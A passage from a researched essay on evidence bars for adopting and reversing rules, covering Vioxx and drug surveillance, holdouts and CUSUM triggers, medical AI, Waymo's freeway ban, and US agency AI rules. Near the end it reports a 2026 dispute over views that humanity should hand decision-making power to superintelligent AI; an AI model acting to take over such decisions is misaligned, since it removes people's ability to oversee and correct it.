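Harms that also occur without the rule are harder to detect. If 1 patient in 1,000 would have kidney failure anyway and the new rule raises that to 2 in 1,000, the extra harm is again 1 in 1,000. But a few cases under the new rule would not show that the rule was responsible, because some would be expected without it. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

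Pivotal drug trials usually enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. They also tend to leave out the people most likely to be harmed. In testimony to the Senate Finance Committee in 2004, David Graham, the FDA scientist who studied Vioxx, compared the people in a drug's trials to a postage stamp and the people who will take it to the whole envelope.

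To measure how often serious problems emerge after approval, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) left the market for safety reasons, received a boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind), or prompted an FDA safety communication. The first of these events typically came 4.2 years after approval. The rate of events was 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval as for those without it, and 1.9 times as high for drugs approved close to a deadline as for other drugs.

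Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn for safety, so most discoveries changed how doctors used a drug without reversing its approval. The figures also depend on how hard people look for safety problems and what they count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* gives a rate of 69% for 52 cancer drugs, but that figure includes ordinary new warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues left out.

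### Finding harms in use

The oldest method is to let doctors and patients report suspected reactions. Voluntary reports work well for a rare and distinctive harm, such as sudden liver failure in healthy young people, but badly for heart attacks, since few doctors will suspect that a painkiller caused an elderly patient's heart attack. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

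Voluntary reports can also raise a false alarm, because doctors are more likely to report bleeding on a new drug than on a familiar one. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding soon after it approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010. To check them, it used the pilot version of Sentinel, an active surveillance system that Congress had called for in 2007. Insurers and health systems in Sentinel keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they run it and return the totals, so the agency can search many millions of people's records without collecting them.

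The pilot found 1.6 stomach and bowel bleeds per 100,000 days among new users of dabigatran, compared with 3.5 among new users of warfarin, the older drug. This quick search adjusted little for differences between the patients. In 2015 Graham and others published a more careful comparison of 134,000 older patients. Dabigatran caused about 28% more major stomach and bowel bleeding than warfarin but far less bleeding in the brain, and slightly fewer patients taking it died. The pilot's results had rightly calmed a panic, but they were wrong about which drug caused more stomach and bowel bleeding.

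The FDA can also order a company to study a risk after approval, and it did so for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Such a study reveals more if it has a comparison group. South Korea long required companies to follow patients on new drugs, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviews 24 of the resulting studies. In one, 40% of patients had an adverse event, and in another 8.5% did. None of the studies had a comparison group, so they can't show how many of those events the drugs caused.

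Whichever method an institution uses, it will check the data repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. A board that tests for harm once at the 2.5% level has a 2.5% chance of finding harm where there is none. Testing every quarter for five years raises that chance to about 12%. A sequential test limits the overall chance of a false alarm by requiring stronger evidence at each check. For 20 checks, requiring a difference of 2.67 standard errors each time instead of 1.96 brings the overall chance back to 2.5%.

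The drawback is that real harms take longer to confirm. Graham described to the senators a large trial of the asthma drug Serevent, in which an early look showed more serious complications among patients on the drug. The result would have been significant in a single test but fell short of the stricter standard for early looks. The trial's monitoring board thought the data were trending toward harm, but recruitment was too slow, and the trial ended without an answer.

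In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham objected to the FDA's standard of proof for drug safety. The FDA asks for 95% certainty that a drug works before approving it, which protects patients, but then treats the drug as safe until someone shows with 95% certainty that it isn't. He pointed out that people take precautions with less certainty than that, since most would carry an umbrella if the forecast gave an 80% chance of rain.

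The break-even formula supports him in principle. If keeping a harmful drug would do as much damage as wrongly withdrawing a good one, a regulator should act once harm is more likely than not. However, his percentages come from significance tests, so they aren't the probability that a drug is harmful. That probability also depends on how plausible the harm was beforehand. An agency that watches hundreds of drugs for hundreds of possible harms will see many "95% certain" signals that are due only to chance.

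### Vioxx

With Vioxx, the harm was plausible from the start. Painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, and blocking the first can cause stomach ulcers. Rofecoxib, the drug in Vioxx, blocks mainly the second. But the first enzyme helps blood clot and the second helps prevent clots, so blocking mainly the second could in theory cause heart attacks and strokes. An FDA reviewer noted this concern in 1999 and wrote that only a larger database could resolve it. The FDA approved the drug that year, based on three- to six-month trials in people at low risk of heart disease.

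The first strong signal came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial that Merck had designed to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group.

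Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could rule this out directly, but naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to produce a fivefold difference on its own. Gurkirpal Singh, an arthritis specialist at Stanford, told the Senate committee that aspirin prevents about 20% to 35%. If naproxen also prevented 35%, the difference would have been only about 1.5-fold.

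Merck's explanation could just about have been right. There were few heart attacks, and the published margin of error for the ratio ran from about 1.4 to 10, so an aspirin-like effect combined with bad luck might have produced the result. The sensible response was a new trial designed to measure heart attacks. Topol and others called for one in 2001, but Merck did not start one and the FDA did not require it.

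In 2002 the FDA added information about heart attacks to the Vioxx label, under "precautions" instead of "warnings". Graham testified that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. The office that had approved the drug was also responsible for acting on its dangers.

Researchers have since disagreed about when the evidence became convincing. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled the randomised trials and calculated that by the end of 2000 patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups. But AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* breaks this down into a ratio of 2.93 against naproxen and only 1.04 against placebo, as would be expected if Merck's explanation were right. The placebo comparison had so few heart attacks that the true ratio could have been anywhere from about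 a third to three.

A later analysis, limited to placebo-controlled trials but including some that Merck had not published, reached the usual 5% threshold of significance by June 2001, according to HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000*. The researchers had all worked as consultants for people suing Merck, and a result that just reaches 5% in one of several checks of the data is weaker than it sounds. The evidence in 2001 was probably too weak to prove that Vioxx caused heart attacks, but it was easily strong enough to justify a new trial and a limit on the high dose, since patients had other painkillers.

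The answer came from a trial that Merck ran hoping to show that Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. About 2,600 people took either the drug or a placebo for up to three years, and 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, four years after VIGOR.

Health records might have revealed the danger of Vioxx sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues went back to the records of British family doctors and compared Vioxx users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who hadn't. This method showed the danger after three years of sales. A second method, which compared each affected patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with their own earlier use, showed it after two years. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports a strong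 signal in European records by the third quarter of 2000.

These reconstructions are encouraging, but they make the task look easier than it was, because the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. The faster British method also tends to exaggerate the danger of a new drug, because people are more likely to have taken it recently than a year earlier, whether or not it harms them. Over the full period, the faster method estimated the extra risk at 83%, and the slower one estimated it at 18%.

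The number of people Vioxx harmed is still disputed. Graham estimated about 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, based on his own study of a California health plan. His better-known figure of 88,000 to 139,000 uses the risks seen in Merck's trials, where the ordinary dose doubled the rate of heart attacks, rather than the increase of half found in his study. The published version of his study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), puts the risk of the high dose at 3.58 times that of a rival drug, with a margin of error from 1.27 to 10.11.

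The Los Angeles Times' *Early Vioxx Alarms Alleged* (2004) reported that Sandra Kweder, the FDA official who objected to Graham's figures, told the senators, "These are not real deaths." Merck's chief executive said nobody could estimate the harm from the available data, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*. Kweder was right that nobody had counted the deaths, but when a harm resembles a common disease, researchers can measure it only by calculation.

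Some estimates are too high. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes worldwide, which is 80 million users multiplied by the 16 extra cases per 1,000 in Merck's last trial. That trial lasted three years, but American users filled an average of about five prescriptions each.

### When monitoring can justify a lower bar

Marks describes accelerated approval and similar schemes as "requiring less evidence up front while promising enhanced scrutiny on the back end". This is reasonable when harms are frequent, quick to appear, easy to measure and reversible. For example, if an AI system rewrites a clinic's appointment reminders, the new text needs little testing beforehand, because the clinic will know within weeks whether more people miss their appointments and can restore the old text in a minute.

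Vioxx met few of these conditions. Heart attacks are easy to record, but most have causes other than the drug, and withdrawing it can't bring back patients who died. Americans had also lost the informal safeguard of other countries trying new drugs first. Bruce Psaty, a professor of medicine, told the Senate committee that in the early 1990s only 2% of new drugs appeared first in the United States, so other countries usually discovered the problems. By the late 1990s, more than 60% appeared there first. Similarly, a hospital that adopts a rule after others have used it for two years can learn from their experience if they publish it.

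Monitoring works worst when everyone has switched. Suppose the hospital network adopts the new rule everywhere and it raises the death rate from 5.0% to 5.25%. With 100,000 patients a year, a rise that large would be unlikely to happen by chance. But a bad flu season could cause the same rise, and with no hospitals still using the old rule for comparison, the board couldn't tell which was responsible.

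The remedy is a randomised holdout, a small group chosen at random to stay on the old practice. Suppose the rule works as promised at first, but a few years later the death rate among patients on it rises to 5.5%.

| | Patients on the new rule | Holdout on the old rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4.5% | 5.0% | The rule works |
| Later year, first possibility | 5.5% | 6.0% | Patients are sicker, but the rule still works |
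| Later year, second possibility | 5.5% | 5.0% | The rule has become harmful |

Without the holdout, the board couldn't tell the last two rows apart. It might abandon a good rule in the first case or keep a bad one in the second.

If the new rule works, keeping 10% of the network's patients on the old rule as a holdout would lead to about 50 extra deaths a year. If the new rule became half a point worse than the old one, it would cause about 500 extra deaths a year, so using a holdout to detect this two years sooner would save about 1,000 lives. On those figures, the holdout is worth having if the chance of such a failure is above about 5% a year.

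Some institutions will find that cost unacceptable, often with good reason. After regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines, the companies offered them to volunteers who had received a placebo. This ended the cleanest comparison for detecting harms that appear slowly, but the vaccines were preventing deaths. A hospital could instead limit the holdout to patients for whom the evidence is weakest. It could also compare each new version of the rule with the previous one, which doesn't require anyone to stay on a practice known to be worse.

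### When the model or the patients change

Unlike a drug, an AI model may change every few months as its developer retrains it. If each change needed a new application, developers would leave known faults in place. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the developer lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

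A hospital could require the same kind of plan from a vendor. The plan might allow retraining on new patients if the updated rule performs at least as well as the original on a fixed set of test cases, but require a new decision before the rule uses a different drug. Such plans are limited because they usually test accuracy, which may not predict whether patients do better, and because they cover only the changes that the developer makes. A model that never changes can still get worse when the conditions in which it is used change.

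Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients the developer had not used. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of patients with an alert developed sepsis.

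Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning changes the score at which an alert sounds, so a hospital could catch more cases by accepting more false alarms. But tuning can't improve the model's ability to rank patients. One measure of that ability is how often a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, which would be 50% for random guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and Wong and colleagues found 63%.

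The same model shows how conditions can drift. In the weeks after Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals, its daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since Covid-19 can cause sepsis. But the University of Michigan judged that too many were false and turned the model off in April 2020.

Alerts are useful to monitor because staff can count them the same day, whereas deaths take months to add up. The hospital network could track how often its rule recommends each treatment, how often doctors override it, and how much of the data it needs is missing. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to check the rule before patients are harmed, though it doesn't prove that the rule has failed.

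### Waymo's freeway ban

Driverless taxis are among the most closely monitored uses of AI. According to Fortune, Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. People still drive most cars, so Waymo has a comparison group that a hospital would have to create.

Five months later, on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". On November 5, three Waymo vehicles had driven into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides in every city that had them, ABC News reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).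 It was the company's second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Carscoops reported that by the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix.

The crash figures and the ban are compatible, because a good average can hide a serious fault in one setting. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the 82% mostly describes city streets. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, so those incidents wouldn't appear in a count of injuries. Even 270 million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably, because American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, or between three and four over that distance.

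The department was probably right to act on near misses, since the fault kept recurring and the next occurrence could have killed a road worker. It also limited the ban to freeways and left the city service running. But if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban puts passengers who switch to ordinary taxis in more danger. The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows it has taken "effective corrective actions", but it hasn't said publicly what evidence would be enough.

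### When the old practice has decayed

Waymo's passengers could take another car, but an institution may find that the practice it wants to return to no longer works as well as it did.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in 2025 among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who had begun using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. Each centre still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could measure how the doctors performed unaided. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

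This is a large drop for such a short time, and loss of skill may not be the only cause. The doctors performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, so they may have been rushed or tired. Patients were not randomised between the two periods, so those in the second may also have had fewer growths to find. The result needs to be replicated, but an institution would be unwise to assume that its staff will keep a skill they seldom use.

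Loss of skill affects the decision to go back. If doctors are out of practice at judging when to start a drug, returning to the hospital's old rule might produce a death rate of 5.3% instead of 5.0%. A new rule that had deteriorated to 5.2% would then still be the better choice until staff had retrained. Loss of skill can also distort a holdout. If the same doctors treat both groups, their unaided work may get worse, which will make the AI system's rule appear to have improved. Holding out whole wards helps prevent this, and the network could rotate other staff through those wards so that everyone stays in practice.

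### Fixing the trigger in advance

People at Merck and the FDA decided what the VIGOR result meant only after they had seen it, when withdrawing Vioxx would have been expensive and embarrassing. A board can avoid this by writing down, before adoption, what result will make it return to the established practice.

Some events should suspend a rule at once. If the hospital's rule recommends a dose above the safe maximum, the board doesn't need statistics to know that something is wrong. For a rise in deaths, the board needs a numerical trigger, and the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method suits this well because it is designed to detect a change.

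Suppose the network keeps a randomly chosen 10% of patients on the old rule as a holdout. Each quarter, staff subtract the holdout's death rate from the death rate on the new rule, multiply the difference in percentage points by 4.8, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. If it passes 3, the network returns to the old rule.

| Quarter | New rule minus holdout, in percentage points | Score for the quarter | Running total |
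|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +0.4 | +1.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +2.4 | 4.8 (trigger) |

The score compares two explanations of the data, that the rule is half a point worse than the old one and that it is half a point better. The 4.8 reflects the number of patients in each group. A total of 3 means recent results are about 20 times as likely under the first explanation. Without the floor at zero, the good early quarters would have hidden the later failure by keeping the total after five quarters at only 1.

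This trigger has acceptable error rates. If the rule keeps working as expected, a false alarm will occur about once every 25 years on average. If the rule becomes half a point worse than the old one, the trigger will take about six months to fire, plus the three months needed to count deaths. Choosing whole wards for the holdout instead of individual patients would lengthen the six months to nine or ten. The board could lower the trigger's threshold if going back is easy, or raise it if staff would need months to relearn the old rule.

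Full reversal is one of several possible responses when the case for an adopted proposal fails. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) recommends that institutions relying on AI claims about people specify in advance what happens if the justification fails. The options include a narrower permitted use, further evidence, withdrawal, and reconsideration of decisions already made. If a benefits agency discovers that an AI system's rule has been wrongly refusing claims, restoring the old rule helps only future applicants, so the agency should also reopen the claims it refused under that rule. It can do this only if it recorded which version of the rule decided each claim.

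## Who sets the bar and who may waive it

The hospital board's cutoff for adopting the new rule depends on how it weighs a death the rule causes against one it prevents. Its threshold for going back to the old practice depends on how much it minds a false alarm. Statisticians can calculate both from the board's judgements, but they can't supply those judgements.

### Whose losses count

Suppose the new rule prevents 500 deaths a year overall but harms patients with kidney disease. Among 10,000 such patients a year, the death rate rises from 5% to 6%, or 100 more deaths, while the other 90,000 patients have 600 fewer. If doctors can tell early who has kidney disease, they can keep those patients on the old rule. If they can't, the board has to choose one rule for everyone. A board that counts all deaths equally will adopt the new rule. To justify rejecting it, the board would have to give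 each extra death among kidney patients at least six times the weight of a death prevented elsewhere, and no trial can show whether that weight is too high.

Each arm of the trial would include only about 2,840 patients with kidney disease, so the trial would have about a 38% chance of detecting their extra deaths at the usual 2.5% significance level.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects to judging medical AI by its average results because patients with rare conditions, or from groups that the training data underrepresents, may be worse off while everyone else gains. That is a good reason to look for such groups before adoption, but a weaker reason to keep the old rule once the board has found one, because 600 other patients will die if the rule stays.

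The same kind of judgement arises outside medicine. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules for AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) points out that a lawyer can tolerate more invented citations in an exploratory memo than in a brief filed with a court. Williams wants researchers to measure how often each tool makes such errors, but leaves the acceptable rate to users, who differ in how much risk they will take.

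### Accepting a risk and imposing one

If the board gives the rule a 40% chance of working, a patient who counts all deaths equally would want it, because 40% is above the break-even of one third. A patient who thinks a death caused by a new rule is twice as bad would need a 50% chance, so they would refuse. If patients can choose, both get what they want, and each risks only their own life. If one rule covers everyone, the board has to overrule one of them.

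Consent therefore justifies a lower evidence bar, as long as patients know what they are accepting. According to Berz, patients under English law don't need to understand how an AI system works, but they are entitled to know when it plays a meaningful part in their care. If doctors know that the system is less reliable for patients like the one they are treating, they may have to say so, but they may not have to if nobody has tested it on such patients. This gives hospitals an unfortunate reason not to test, because finding a weakness could oblige their doctors to disclose it.

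People who live near a gas pipeline can't opt out of a new rule for it, but they didn't consent to the existing rule either, and keeping that rule puts them at risk if it is unsafe. A public agency therefore doesn't always need stronger evidence to change such a rule. Lack of consent should change what evidence the agency collects more than how confident it has to be. An average benefit isn't enough when the people a change makes worse off can't leave, so the agency should find out who they are and whether it can protect or compensate them. It should also explain in public how it weighed their losses.

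### When to follow a better system

Staff who work with an AI system need to know when they may overrule it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes AI preemptionism, the view that a demonstrably more reliable system's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. The argument comes from work on human authorities by the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion with its verdict tends to make you less accurate.

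Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department and 100 of them need to stay in hospital. An AI system correctly judges 95% of those who need to stay and 95% of those who don't. A doctor correctly judges 80% of each group, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI system's.

| | Patients | AI system is right | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 770 | 760 | 760 |
| The system would admit, the doctor would not | 55 | 19 | 36 |
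| The doctor would admit, the system would not | 175 | 171 | 4 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 800 |

A doctor who overrules the system whenever they disagree makes 150 more mistakes than one who never overrules it, which supports preemptionism. But when the system would admit a patient and the doctor would not, the doctor is right about two-thirds of the time. Most patients are well, so the system's false alarms outnumber the sick patients the doctor misses.

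Lange argues that people should weigh an AI system's verdict along with their other evidence. A reliable system can still lack information its user has, and a long run of success makes users assume that it has already accounted for everything. The system also shows no sign of uncertainty that might warn them of a mistake. If it gives no reasons, a doctor who discards their own reasoning has no other reasoning to rely on.

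In practice Lange's rule is to defer unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Berz argues that accuracy alone is never enough for English negligence law to require a doctor to use or follow AI, since a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one. Regulators must also have approved the tool, and a body such as NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, must have endorsed it. Doctors must know in advance what it is for and where it performs badly. If these conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the tool has to explain why, and unease is not a sufficient reason. Before the law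 requires a doctor to follow a particular recommendation, the doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it.

Suppose the system recommends admitting a patient whom the doctor would send home, and it can't show why. A preemptionist would admit the patient. According to the table, that decision is correct only 35% of the time, but it may still be the better policy. It keeps 19 sick people in hospital and admits 36 healthy ones, which is worthwhile if sending a sick person home is more than about twice as bad as admitting a healthy one.

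Lange's rule would usually give the same answer. The doctor's own reading of the same chart isn't new evidence, but knowing that the laboratory had mixed up a blood sample would be. The rule's weakness is that the doctor has to guess what evidence the system used, which is hard when it gives no explanation. Its advantage over preemptionism is that the doctor keeps looking for mistakes like the mixed-up sample.

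Berz argues that the doctor has no duty to admit the patient, because nobody can interpret the recommendation. The doctor may use their own judgement and should record the reasons. This protects careful doctors, but it relies heavily on explanations, and a system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Berz replies that drug trials meet clear standards and AI validation doesn't yet. If so, a system that has improved patients' outcomes in a good randomised trial should need less explanation than one that has only scored well on old records.

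Here the doctor could repeat the blood test before deciding. The hospital could also compile its own version of the table by following up patients after each kind of disagreement. It could then tell doctors which disagreements to settle in the system's favour, so they wouldn't have to work out when to defer to it in the middle of a shift.

### What US agencies must do

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main rules for how federal agencies use AI. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace them to a decade of advocacy that shaped a memo under President Biden, which the Trump administration then replaced with its own. The current version, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is known as M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material,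 binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For each such use, an agency must:

- test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use;
- write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process;
- have someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool review that assessment;
- obtain a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
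- monitor the tool, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight;
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop any high-impact use of AI that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. This exemption fits the argument that consent justifies a lower bar.

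However, the memo requires agencies to test a tool without specifying how good the results must be, so the person who signs for the risk largely sets the evidence bar. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver, which the earlier memo did not spell out, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. These safeguards are useful, but the memo also makes the same officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

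Agencies have some discretion over which AI uses count as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised them that many uses in hiring do not. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complained that agencies were interpreting the standard too cautiously while the average hire took 87 days. According to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), AI output isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently checks the evidence and reaches their own conclusion. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the use counts as high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

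That distinction is right, but an agency can easily misjudge which side of it a tool is on. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. Testing for accuracy wouldn't remove the concern. Mukundan and colleagues describe a system that correctly predicts how long employees stay in a job. Its predictions don't justify an employer in rejecting low-scoring applicants as lazy, since people also leave because of bad working conditions.

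Real review also takes staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency monitored them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured human involvement and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". An agency in Rojas's position can't honestly use OPM's reasoning to avoid the high-impact requirements, because that reasoning depends on someone having time to check.

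### Rules that AI drafted

Under OPM's guidance, an agency should also treat the use of AI to draft hiring material as high-impact if an official adopts the draft without a substantive, documented review. By the same logic, using Gemini to write a pipeline safety rule that Transportation Department staff only proofread would be high-impact, since the rule affects public safety. But the guidance applies only to hiring, and the department would make its own determination.

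In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously approved an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, the councilman who proposed it, revealed this only after it had taken effect. The vote was a check on whether members wanted the ordinance, but they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes that AI systems make.

A court that reviews a federal rule may have trouble finding out what AI contributed. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, asking an AI system for a first draft doesn't by itself create a federal record. The draft may become one if the agency circulates it or relies on it, but even then the agency may sometimes destroy it once a later version exists. New York's courts are stricter with their own staff. Williams notes that they keep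 the prompts judges and employees write, and that those prompts are open to audit. Berz argues that a court may draw conclusions against a hospital that fails to keep information about its AI system. A similar rule for agencies would give them a reason to save their prompts and drafts.

### Why a signature is not evidence

Many of these safeguards depend on a person reviewing the AI's work and signing for it. Since June 2026, judges in New York's courts may likewise require anyone who files a document written with AI to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases.

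Williams argues that such rules substitute procedure for missing evidence. To decide how carefully to check a tool's work, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. For most legal work, nobody has measured all three. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses. Williams points out that such courses can't teach the tools' error rates, because nobody knows them.

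Review also catches some errors much more reliably than others. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. But a draft gives no sign of a relevant case that the AI left out, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Suppose that among 1,000 drafts, 50 contain an invented case and another 50 omit an important one. If reviewers catch 90% of the invented cases and 10% of the omissions, 50 faulty drafts still reach the court, signed like the rest.

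Lawyers have good evidence for one kind of software, which searches a fixed collection of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. People can check a sample by hand to estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted the software on that basis for over a decade. Drafting is harder to measure because there is rarely a single correct answer. An agency could estimate how well its reviewers work, though, by removing an important requirement from some drafts and counting how often they notice. A signature would still show who is responsible.

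### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge but did not name Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

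Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

All these companies sell AI, so their leaders have commercial reasons both to reassure the public and to criticise one another. Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply. The vasopressin rule's developers had to weigh deaths against drug doses when they set its reward, and the software learned to act on those values, even though choosing when to start the drug looks like a task. People can keep control of such decisions only if they know the values are there and choose them deliberately.

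### Separate people for separate jobs

An institution can protect its evidence bar by making different people responsible for proposing a rule, testing it, deciding on it and waiving the usual requirements.

| Job | In the hospital network | In a government agency | Danger of combining it with another job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The vendor or the network's engineers | The office that wants the new rule | Proposers who also test can report only their best result |
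| Test | A university team that holds the data | An evaluator outside that office | Testers who also decide can choose a standard that fits the result |
| Decide | The board, with patients' representatives | The agency's head, within limits set by law | Deciders who also propose are judging their own idea |
| Waive in an emergency | A senior doctor with no part in the project | A senior official outside the office | Proposers who can also waive never have to meet the bar |

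The testers tell the board how large the effect is and who gains or loses, and the board applies the weights it chose in advance. Since decision-makers tend to fear blame for adopting a bad rule more than for delaying a good one, someone should also report how many deaths each month of delay is likely to cause.

Separating these roles takes time and people. A small hospital may not have enough of either, but it could exchange reviewers with another hospital. Separate job titles won't help if everyone reports to a director who has already promised to adopt the rule, or if the testers and the board both ask for advice from the AI system that proposed the rule.

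An emergency is a weaker reason to lower the bar than it seems. If an epidemic doubled the hospital network's patients, the lives saved by a good rule and the lives lost to a bad one would both double, so the break-even probability would still be one third. Each month of waiting would do more harm, but the trial would also enrol enough patients in about three and a half months instead of seven. The case for a waiver is much stronger when the established practice has broken down, for example because a drug has run out, since the new rule then has to beat something worse.

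The Covid-19 pandemic showed that randomised trials can produce results quickly enough to guide treatment in an emergency. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients without a randomised trial showing that it helped. That same month, British researchers began RECOVERY, a simple randomised trial in ordinary hospitals. In June it found that the drug didn't help. In the final figures, 27.0% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% on usual care. The FDA revoked its authorisation in June, and a day later RECOVERY's researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

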